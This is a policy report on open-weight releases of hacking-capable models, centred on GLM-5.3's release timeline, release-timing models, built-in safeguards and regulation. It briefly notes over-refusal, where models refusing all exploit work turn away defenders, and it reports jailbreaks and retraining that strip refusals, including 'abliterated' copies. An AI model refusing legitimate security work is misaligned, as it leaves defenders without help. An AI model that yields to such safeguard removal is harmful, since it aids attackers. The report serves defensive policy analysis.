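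The biology results were more worrying. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to Zhang. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights could add to biological risk, but still published them.

Tse and colleagues now call worst-case testing a necessary step for open-weight releases. But their summary of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 release mentions only safety evaluations, not a deliberately retrained version. CAISI, too, tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training in place. The baseline has also changed, since OpenAI could point to open models nearly as capable as gpt-oss, while GLM-5.3 scored far above every earlier open model at building exploits.

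Even a thorough test's results go out of date. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in 59 days through further training alone. To estimate the worst case for GLM-5.2, a tester would have had to do much of that training or guess its effect. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that today's tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

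The third step is to set thresholds before seeing the results. Tse and colleagues use three zones. A developer publishes a model in the green zone, restricts or stages its release in the yellow zone, and suspends its release in the red zone. They want open-weight models to reach each zone at a lower level of ability than closed ones, because the developer can't intervene later. They refer to a companion framework for the red lines. They also ask developers to weigh the model's abilities against where people will run it, who might misuse it and how well society could cope.

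With such a broad judgement, a developer that wants to publish can easily conclude that it may. A numerical rule would make that harder. For example, a developer could decide in advance that if its model reaches the top level on more than two of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities, partners will get it four months before the public. GLM-5.3 reached that level on eight in Japan AISI's tests, so under this hypothetical rule its weights would not have been published until mid-December.

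Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter testing for models that are much less capable than the best closed models. This saves effort where a release probably adds little risk, but it means that the same hacking ability will require less scrutiny as closed models improve. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can add up over several releases, and ask developers to review the thresholds regularly.

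The last step is to record the decision. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, proposes a memorandum that names the groups affected, estimates when each would get a comparable model anyway, and gives the evidence. It should also list the events that would reopen the decision, such as a rival's release or a partner's failure to deliver promised fixes. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test again after any major change in post-training, a rule that would have covered GLM-5.3.

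### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, customers could at first use it through Z.ai's paid API, its coding subscription and its development software. The company promised to release the weights two weeks after launch, following what TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) described as additional safety evaluation.

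Axios reported that Z.ai also created a tier for selected security partners, who would use the model in controlled environments. Since ordinary customers had access too, this tier was presumably for sensitive security work. Tse and colleagues give a slightly different order, with partners evaluating the model before general access began. Some partners may have had it before the announcement.

The wait was shorter than planned. The consultancy noze, in *GLM-5.3*, dates publication to 25 August, 11 days after the announcement, when Z.ai created the model's repository on Hugging Face. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the weights of the smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as published while those of the full model were still to come. People had already been using Flash on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who had made it.

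Reports disagree about the full model's size and licence. eWeek gives 700 billion parameters, but Z.ai's repository record, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753.3 billion, of which the model uses about 40 billion for each token. The record also shows that Z.ai wrote its own licence for the full model. Flash and the older GLM-5.2 have the standard MIT licence, which is probably why some reports list it for GLM-5.3 too.

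The custom licence follows the MIT text closely but adds one condition, according to noze. If a company sells access to the model as a service, and it and its affiliates have taken in more than $10 billion over any twelve months, it must pass a Z.ai security review before commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition does not apply to companies that build the model into a finished product or only pass requests on to another host.

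The clause could give Z.ai some influence over how the biggest cloud companies guard against misuse. It does nothing about smaller hosts or criminals, who can ignore a licence. It could also protect Z.ai's sales from the competitors best able to undercut its prices.

Z.ai did not restrict who could download the weights, although Hugging Face lets publishers approve each request by hand. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration copy of Z.ai's application form for partners, uses that feature. By 2 September, noze reports, users had downloaded the full model 94,403 times and Flash 441,348 times. Other people had also published compressed versions of the full model, one set of which had 74,544 downloads, so deleting Z.ai's repository by then would have achieved very little.

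### What 11 days could achieve

Eleven days is enough time to run many tests, since Japan AISI later needed only about 74 hours to run ExploitBench on GLM-5.3. A developer could also use the time to check how easily people get past the model's refusals, and retrain it if they succeed. But Z.ai's extra work left much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability unprotected. Anthropic later got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques, and the model refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks.

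The time was far too short for repairs, since maintainers took two weeks on average just to patch a serious flaw that Anthropic reported.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a partner puts a protection in place before the weights come out and before skilled attackers get a comparable model elsewhere:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which partners finish their protections, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's illustrative values are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 a year, which correspond to average waits of about five months for partners and 13 months for attackers. They give these chances:

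| Head start | Chance that the protection comes first |
|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 1 year | 70% |
| No time limit | 72% |

Going from 11 days to four months makes a large difference, but going from one year to forever makes almost none, because after a year attackers have often found another model. This pattern is more reliable than the percentages, since the inputs are assumptions. The formula also covers only one protection and doesn't account for how many people that protection reaches.

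Z.ai named the publication date before it had finished testing. A delay improves security more if the publication date depends on the test results. Commey suggests tying publication to milestones such as tested patches and coverage of important open-source components. The developer would still need a final deadline, or one slow partner could block the release indefinitely.

### What other developers chose

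Commey compares the time between announcement and full weights for five models. With GLM-5.3 added, the list is:

| Model | Developer | Days until the full weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI | 264 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Meta | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek | 0 |
| gpt-oss (2025) | OpenAI | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Z.ai | 11 |

Z.ai's delay for security reasons was therefore no longer than the gap between Moonshot opening its hosted service and publishing Kimi K3's weights. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 during that gap. A short delay is more useful if outside testers get the model during it, especially if the developer is willing to change its plans if the testers find a serious problem.

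Developers that publish a model's weights on the day they announce it can differ greatly in how much they prepared. OpenAI retrained and tested gpt-oss before announcing it. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence on the day of its announcement, along with six smaller models. In 2025, the French company Mistral divided its models by size, publishing the weights of Small 3.1 and selling the larger Medium 3 without publishing its weights. This protected the income from its better model and let Mistral add safeguards to it later.

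Fewer people can also run a published model themselves when it is very large. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, while the larger version of gpt-oss needs one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. But people who cannot afford 64 chips can pay a hosting company to run the model for them.

### Whether restraint delays attackers or defenders

Delaying the release of a model's weights may hold back only defenders. An intelligence service might steal a similar model, buy access through a middleman or build its own, while a volunteer maintainer has none of these options. Commey models when a delay has this effect.

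It has three groups: skilled attackers, defenders spread across many organisations, and opportunists who would attack only if it were easy. If the developer withholds the model, each group i has a constant chance per year, λᵢ, of getting an adequate substitute. The average wait is then 1/λᵢ years. Let q be how useful the model is to a group. The ability that immediate publication adds at time t is:

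added ability = q × e^(−λᵢ × t)

The exponential term is the chance that the group would still have no substitute by then. With Commey's baseline rates, 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, and q set to 1 for everyone, publication adds this much after one year:

skilled attackers: e^(−0.95) = 0.39

defenders: e^(−0.70) = 0.50

Commey's main result is that publishing a model's weights helps defenders more than it helps skilled attackers. This depends on the assumption that skilled attackers find substitutes for the model faster than defenders do. The result would reverse if defenders were faster, perhaps because vetted programmes admitted most of them. It can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

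Opportunists have almost no other way to get such a model, so publication gives them nearly the full 1.00. If they do much harm, withholding the weights may be right even though it delays defenders more than it delays skilled attackers.

To compare policies, Commey adds up benefits minus harms over time, counting later years for less, and subtracts a one-off cost for weights that nobody can recall. In the simplest version, publication becomes the better choice once skilled attackers find substitutes fast enough. Rearranged, the condition is:

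publish if g > ρ / (λ + ρ)

Here λ is the skilled attackers' rate and ρ is the yearly discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35. The term g combines the other effects of publication. It is the gain for defenders and ordinary users, minus the harm from opportunists' attacks and the loss from irreversibility, all divided by the harm skilled attackers would do if they had the model from the start.

With λ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 27%, so publication is better if those other net gains exceed 27% of that harm. If skilled attackers would get a substitute in four months on average, as the shortest estimates of the capability lag might suggest, λ is 3 and the threshold falls to 10%.

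These percentages depend heavily on the discount rate, because delay has value in this version only if later harm counts for less. At a rate of 5% a year, the first figure would fall from 27% to 5%. In practice, delay may also leave attackers fewer flaws to exploit, which would make it more valuable.

Commey's fuller version adds the defenders' head start and treats large gaps in ability as disproportionately harmful. With the baseline values, a head start of 1.72 years followed by publication is best, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, immediate publication with safeguards is best in 44%, a head start in 31%, permanent control in 18% and publication with minimal restrictions in 7%. These are shares of the combinations Commey chose to try, not probabilities. When Commey widens the ranges of values, permanent control is best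 in 32%.

The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently of each other. A rival's open release breaks that assumption, because everyone gets the weights on the same day. A small extension shows the effect. Suppose Commey's rates cover every route except a rival's release, opportunists have no other route, and a rival will publish a comparable model in six months on average. This adds 2 to each group's rate. The ability that a developer adds by publishing now, measured after one year, becomes:

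| Group | No rival release | Rival expected in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Defenders | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Opportunists | 1.00 | 0.14 |

All three figures fall by about 86%. The rival makes one developer's restraint matter much less, but that restraint still delays opportunists the most in this example. Over three months, the figures would fall by only 39%. Waiting alone can therefore still be worthwhile for a few months if defenders use the time, but it has little effect over a year if a rival is likely to publish.

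### Commercial reasons to publish or wait

Developers also publish weights because it is good for business. Commey notes that open weights can attract users, set a technical standard and make a competitor's paid product less valuable. Meta said in 2024 that developers could run its largest Llama model themselves for about half of what OpenAI's GPT-4o cost, and acknowledged that a large community of Llama users also benefits Meta.

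Developers of closed models have commercial reasons to withhold weights, because hosted access brings them subscriptions, data about customers and control over what other companies build. Three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with similar hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He may be right, but OpenAI sells access to closed models that compete with open ones. Z.ai argued on the day of the launch that defenders need open models too, while it was selling subscriptions to GLM-5.3 for $18 to $168 a month.

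Neither open-weight nor closed developers pay for most of the harm that attackers do. In Commey's account, a company weighs its profit against only the share of the harm it bears. Suppose publishing a model's weights earns a company an extra $50 million and causes $200 million in losses from attacks. If the company bears 10% of the losses, it gains $30 million by publishing, while everyone together is $150 million worse off before counting the benefits to users. A closed developer can also withhold weights for too long, because it keeps the subscription income and does not pay for the attacks that better-equipped defenders would have stopped.

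A short delay need not hurt an open developer's business much. While Z.ai held back the weights, other hosts couldn't offer the full model, so anyone who wanted it had to get it through Z.ai. A longer delay is riskier, because customers may move to a rival that publishes first. If several open developers waited for the same period, each would risk losing fewer customers, and attackers would also have to wait longer.

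## Building safeguards into the weights

After a developer publishes a model, the only protections in every copy are those built into the weights. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added several layers to GLM-5.3, including systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are included in the download, because screening and monitoring run outside the model.

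Developers have four main ways to put protection into the weights:

| Method | How it should work |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model learns to decline harmful requests |
| Data filtering | The model never sees the hazardous text, so it cannot learn from it |
| Unlearning | Further training damages hazardous knowledge and spares the rest |
| Tamper-resistant training | The developer simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that they make little progress |

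Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them burdensome. A safeguard's value therefore depends on how hard it is to remove and who is trying to remove it.

### Refusal training

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or evading a victim's defences. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks, which did not mention a malicious purpose. CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards also allowed exploit-building. Judging requests by their stated purpose won't stop attackers who describe their work as research. A model that refuses all exploit work will also turn away defenders, as Hugging Face found in July.

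The non-profit SaferAI got a starker result, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test. Part of that difference may come from screening that is separate from Claude's weights and would not be included if a model's weights were published.

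Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and others posted altered copies of the model within days of its release.

### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's behaviour only superficially and leaves its underlying abilities intact, so a little more training can bring them back out. If a model never learned an ability, it should be harder to train into it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

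The researchers, from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered text. For the others, they used a list of keywords to flag documents related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a small classifier in the last stage to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering accounted for less than 1% of the total computation.

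They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on dual-use biology. A model can score 46% on it by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for blind guessing. So the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version that never showed the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

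The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had targeted. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack over 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful examples.

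The improvement is large, but the attack cost only roughly $140, assuming $4 per chip-hour. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the attacker's main obstacle, because creating the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000.

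The filtered models still did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The experiment was also limited to small models without chat training, and it used quiz questions, which are a better measure of a model's knowledge than of its abilities.

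Later work supports the main finding for other subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine, which did less damage to harmless knowledge than removing whole documents. Filtering worked better on larger models, and the largest needed 7,000 times as much computation to learn the same amount of medicine. That model had only 1.8 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

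Filtering has been less successful in other cases. The same paper on protein models cites a study of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, but fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of the model's dual-use abilities. Casper and colleagues cite a filter that proved ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suggest that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics, but developers rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to compare them.

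### Unlearning and removable parts

A developer with a finished model can try unlearning instead of paying for a new training run. One common method, RMU, disturbs the model's internal representation of hazardous text while trying to preserve the rest. The weakness is that the same weights hold both hazardous and other knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey of work up to the middle of that year, concludes that people who have the weights can recover what leading methods suppress.

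Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent that recovery, but it has not worked well so far. O'Brien and colleagues left out one prominent method, TAR, because it was expensive and delicate, and because in earlier tests it had resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

Two newer methods collect hazardous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove before publication, while keeping the full version for vetted users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small modules to the model at the start of training, one for each sensitive subject. Text on a sensitive subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. Removing the module leaves a model much like one trained on filtered data. This method costs less than filtering because one training run yields every combination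 of modules.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start from a finished model instead. Many large models contain blocks of weights called "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues add new experts and train them on hazardous text, while training the old ones on general text so that they lose hazardous knowledge through disuse. The researchers then remove the new experts and use a light round of RMU to reduce any hazardous knowledge that remains.

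On the Qwen3.5 model, this reduced the WMDP-Bio score to 32.4%, not far above guessing, while a general-knowledge score changed by less than three points. After another 250 million tokens of ordinary training, the WMDP-Bio score rose to 42.8%. With the best rival method, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. But in Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer keeps the removable experts attached during this further training and removes them afterwards. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts to absorb what the model relearns, so the result is weaker evidence about deliberate retraining by outsiders.

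### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

A model can be an excellent coding assistant without knowing how to grow a biological virus, but it can't repair a memory error without understanding how the error arises. The input that shows a repair works may also be the one that triggers the flaw. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for filtering.

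*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that puts a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them. For biology, general text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge. For hacking, where hazardous and legitimate knowledge overlap, the researchers had to add 4,173 harmless security documents to the 849 hazardous ones because the model otherwise tended to refuse legitimate questions. Their keywords for practical attack work include the names of two fuzzing tools, AFL and libFuzzer. A filter built on such words would remove some of the knowledge defenders need most.

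Coding ability is also what many customers pay for. The Deep Ignorance filter could discard 8% of the documents because few buyers of a general model would miss them. A developer that discarded a similar share of its code and technical discussion might lose customers to a competitor that kept everything.

Missing facts are also a smaller obstacle in hacking, because an AI agent attacking a program can often read its source code, look up the documentation and run the program to see what happens. The agent is in much the same position as the filtered biology models that were given the answer in a passage.

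Even the shortage of training data, which gives O'Brien and colleagues much of their hope, mostly disappears for hacking, because an attacker can build practice tasks from old, public vulnerabilities and use a program to check the results. No program can check as quickly whether a laboratory procedure would produce a dangerous virus.

Filtering the base model's data would also not affect post-training, the stage that gave GLM-5.3 its gains in exploit-building. A developer could leave exploit-building out of that stage, and Kimi K3's strong coding scores and weak exploit scores suggest that this need not ruin a coding model. But someone else with enough chips and skill could train a published model to build exploits.

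*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) addresses that problem by studying whether a developer can prevent a model from later learning a chosen ability from new data, while keeping the model useful for everything else. This would be the most valuable kind of safeguard against hacking, and probably the hardest to build, because training on ordinary coding also seems to make a model better at building exploits.

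### Attempts to weaken hacking ability

Tests of both methods with removable parts have included cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four special subjects, including cybersecurity. Removing a subject's module worked about as well as filtering out its text. In further tests with models of up to five billion parameters, the effect grew with model size.

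However, their cybersecurity text came from academic papers, and ordinary code stayed in the general part. The score measures how well a model predicts such papers, so a model could do badly on it and still write exploits. Jin and colleagues also report substantially lower scores for all three models they tried, but they used WMDP-Cyber, which is also a knowledge test, in this case of hazardous cyber knowledge. A convincing result would need a test like ExploitBench, where the model has to build the exploit.

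While training Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" its hacking abilities, ITPro reported. The same model made a big gain in coding, according to The Decoder. A developer of open weights would want that combination, but it doesn't show how much hacking ability the training removed.

Results for the next model, Opus 4.8, do not settle the matter. Anthropic found that, without safeguards, it did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most hacking tests but far worse than Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, it scored 38.1% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. But it also scored lower on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another language, with 60.7% compared with 80.1%. Opus 4.8 may therefore simply be worse at programming. To isolate the effect of the weakening, Anthropic would have to train two copies of one model,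 one with the weakening and one without, and publish both sets of scores.

### Testing a built-in safeguard

A claim that a safeguard resists tampering means little without the attacker's budget. The studies above used very different ones:

| Study | Further training | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 305 million tokens | The hazardous subject |
| Jin and colleagues | 250 million tokens | Ordinary training data |
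| Roland and colleagues | About 0.5 million tokens | The removed subject |

Roland and colleagues say that their budget represents a limited attacker, and that more data or computation should partly restore the missing capabilities even in a model trained on filtered text. For hacking, testers should state the attacker's money, time and skill as well as a token count. They should let the attacker use reinforcement learning on exploit tasks, since that is how Z.ai improved GLM-5.3, and provide source code, documentation and debugging tools during the final test. One budget could match a lone expert with $1,000 and another a company with $1 million, because a safeguard that stops the expert may not slow the company for long.

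Tests of a safeguard should measure how much it weakens the legitimate skills closest to the dangerous ones, such as reviewing code, reproducing a reported flaw and writing a correct patch. A small change in general knowledge does not show that the model has kept these skills. If they decline as much as exploit-building does, the safeguard has made the model worse at security work in general instead of selectively reducing the dangerous ability.

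Several teams that did not design the safeguard should try separately to break it. Suppose each team has a 5% chance of success. The chance that 20 independent teams all fail is 0.95^20, or 36%. If 100 equally skilled teams try after publication, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99%. A safeguard can therefore pass every test before publication even if somebody will almost certainly break it afterwards.

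### What a higher cost of misuse would buy

Because altered weights are easy to copy, the cost of breaking a safeguard falls mainly on whoever does it first. If breaking one takes $500,000 and specialist staff, most criminals will not attempt it, but a state or a large gang could. A state would probably keep its version private, and a gang might sell access to it, so less capable attackers could still have to wait. That delay would help if defenders used it to get more fixes installed.

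A safeguard in a new model also restricts access only to abilities that older open models lack. Attackers can already download GLM-5.3, and no later release can make it less capable. If the next open model is only slightly better at building exploits, even a perfect safeguard would prevent little harm. The safeguard would prevent much more harm if the new model could reliably carry out a long intrusion by itself, which GLM-5.3 cannot do.

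## Laws on publishing, hosting and running open models

Anyone who holds a model's weights can eventually remove its safeguards, so control also depends on rules for the developer that publishes the weights, the website that stores them, the company that rents out computers to run them, and the user. As of December 2026, most AI-specific rules apply to the developer. They mainly require it to test, document or register a model, and few would let an official block a release because the model is good at hacking.

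### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including by offering the weights for download. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the duties, which began in August 2025. Every developer must document its model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, including by simulating misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

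An open-source licence exempts a developer only from documenting the model and informing companies that build on it, and only if the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude licences that restrict use above a certain scale or require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. GLM-5.3-Flash, which has an MIT licence, should qualify, but the full GLM-5.3 may not, because Z.ai requires a security review from the largest companies that sell access to it.

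For hacking, the extra duties matter most, and they depend on how the Act identifies systemic risk. It presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per token for each parameter in use. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross the line at:

10^25 / (6 × 40 × 10^9) ≈ 42 trillion tokens

A model of this design trained on 20 trillion tokens would reach about half the threshold. GLM-5.3 could therefore fall below it, even though it builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The threshold is based on the size of the whole training run, and much of the model's hacking skill came from a small part of that run. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, but people may have copied the weights by the time it does so.

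The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require the developer to restrict or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In late August it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. Arab48 notes that the Commission did not name the companies and that a request does not imply wrongdoing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within the EU that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

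A recall order can make a developer take down its own files but has no effect on copies that others hold. Fines are hard to collect from a company with no property in Europe. A developer can try to avoid the Act by excluding the EU from its licence, as Tencent did with some of its Hunyuan models. This does not stop Europeans from downloading the files.

People who alter a model mostly have no duties under the Act either. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest checking whether the alteration used more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who posts an "abliterated" GLM-5.3 would normally have no duties under these rules.

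### State and federal law in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The law does not forbid publishing weights, but it requires these developers to publish a report when they release such a model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

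It also does not cover the models at issue here. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have crossed 10^26, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Federal policy has mostly moved away from AI regulation. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of advanced models to report to the government, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, Özcan and colleagues write. In December 2025 Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and tied some federal funding to states' compliance with his policy, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's law remains in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

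The export powers that the Commerce Department used against Fable 5 in June are poorly suited to open weights, because US export rules generally do not cover technology that is already public. The department briefly had a rule on model weights, with the same 10^26 threshold, but the rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

The department has a separate power to ban technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It could try to use this power to stop American companies from hosting or using a Chinese model. That would affect American firms that use the model to save money far more than it would affect criminals, who could download the files from a server abroad.

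### China's export catalogue

Developers worldwide now mostly choose Chinese open-weight models, so China's government is often the only one that can act before the weights are released. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. In the meantime, they ordered companies to register exports of those technologies in advance.

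The registration duty is already in force. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, says the duty covers licensing model weights for use abroad and stresses that registering is not the same as getting a licence. The duty's exact scope is unsettled, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) by the US law firm Akin, but companies seem to assume that it includes publishing weights. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account linked to Chinese state television, reported that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

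The licences and bans were still only a proposal on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared. Under the proposal, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three tests:

- It took at least 10^26 calculations to train.
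- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as overall performance, a specialised skill or how much people use it.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes these tests as applying to models trained on "important data", meaning data that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. Jincheng Tongda & Neal and ChinaTalk treat training data as a separate ground for control, which would subject many more models to the rules. On their reading, a successor to GLM-5.3 with a similar size and training budget would need a licence only if it made a top-ten list. It is quite likely to make one, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count and ranking highly in one narrow skill may be enough.

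Two other entries concern hacking directly. Akin reports that it would be illegal to export AI tools that generate malicious code and evade detection if they met certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would need a licence. It is unclear whether a general coding model that can also write exploits would count as a malicious-code tool. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think the answer may depend on whether the technology is mainly meant for sensitive targets, and Z.ai could say that GLM-5.3 is not mainly meant for them.

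The proposal is also lenient towards open release. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026), the commerce ministry plans automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, so a company could essentially file and publish at once. Technology that is already public would need no licence. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that the proposal does not name GLM-5.3, whose published weights would be exempt. According to ChinaTalk, companies have a reason to rush out their largest models before the rules become final.

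So far, the proposal seems to have made developers more cautious than its text requires. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro's poor result in Hacktron's test of the PHP flaws is consistent with this account. But Alibaba also earns more from a model that only it can host, and Moonshot's previous model was already weak at exploits. If the ministry grants open releases automatic licences, developers will have less reason to hold back.

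China's other rules add little on this point. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to open and closed models but mainly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. Tse and colleagues write that a national standards committee urges developers and open-source communities to agree on forbidden uses and to warn people who download a model, but this guidance is not binding.

### Repositories and the copies they hold

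Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company that uploads a model, not the repository that stores it, is responsible for it under the AI Act. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting sites to deal with reported illegal content, but the weights of a general-purpose model are not illegal to possess or share. Repositories therefore mostly decide for themselves what to remove.

Hugging Face has occasionally acted against models it hosts. In 2022, it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. But it lists thousands of "abliterated" models, which have been modified to stop refusing requests, and this suggests that it does not consider such changes a reason to delete a model.

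Tse and colleagues regard hosting sites and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control after publication, and suggest that they check customers and monitor use. They also cite research showing that the original conditions of use often get lost when people alter a model and upload it again. A site could recognise altered copies by fingerprints hidden in the weights, though a determined person can remove these fingerprints. Even if one site does all this well, people may just move to another, such as China's ModelScope, or share files directly.

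Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which Nvidia confirmed in September, does not change the law that applies to the site, since both companies are American. But it may affect what Hugging Face chooses to do. Nvidia campaigned against banning open models, and it has a commercial reason to keep downloads easy because it sells the chips people need to run the models. The US government may also find it easier to put pressure on Nvidia, which needs its approval for exports, than on Hugging Face when it was independent.

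A repository has the most control over a model before its release. If Hugging Face had agreed to hold back a model like GLM-5.3 until outside testers had finished, the developer would have had to wait or find another site, and might have chosen to wait. About a week after publication, too many people had copies for any site to recall the model.

### Renting machines and serving models

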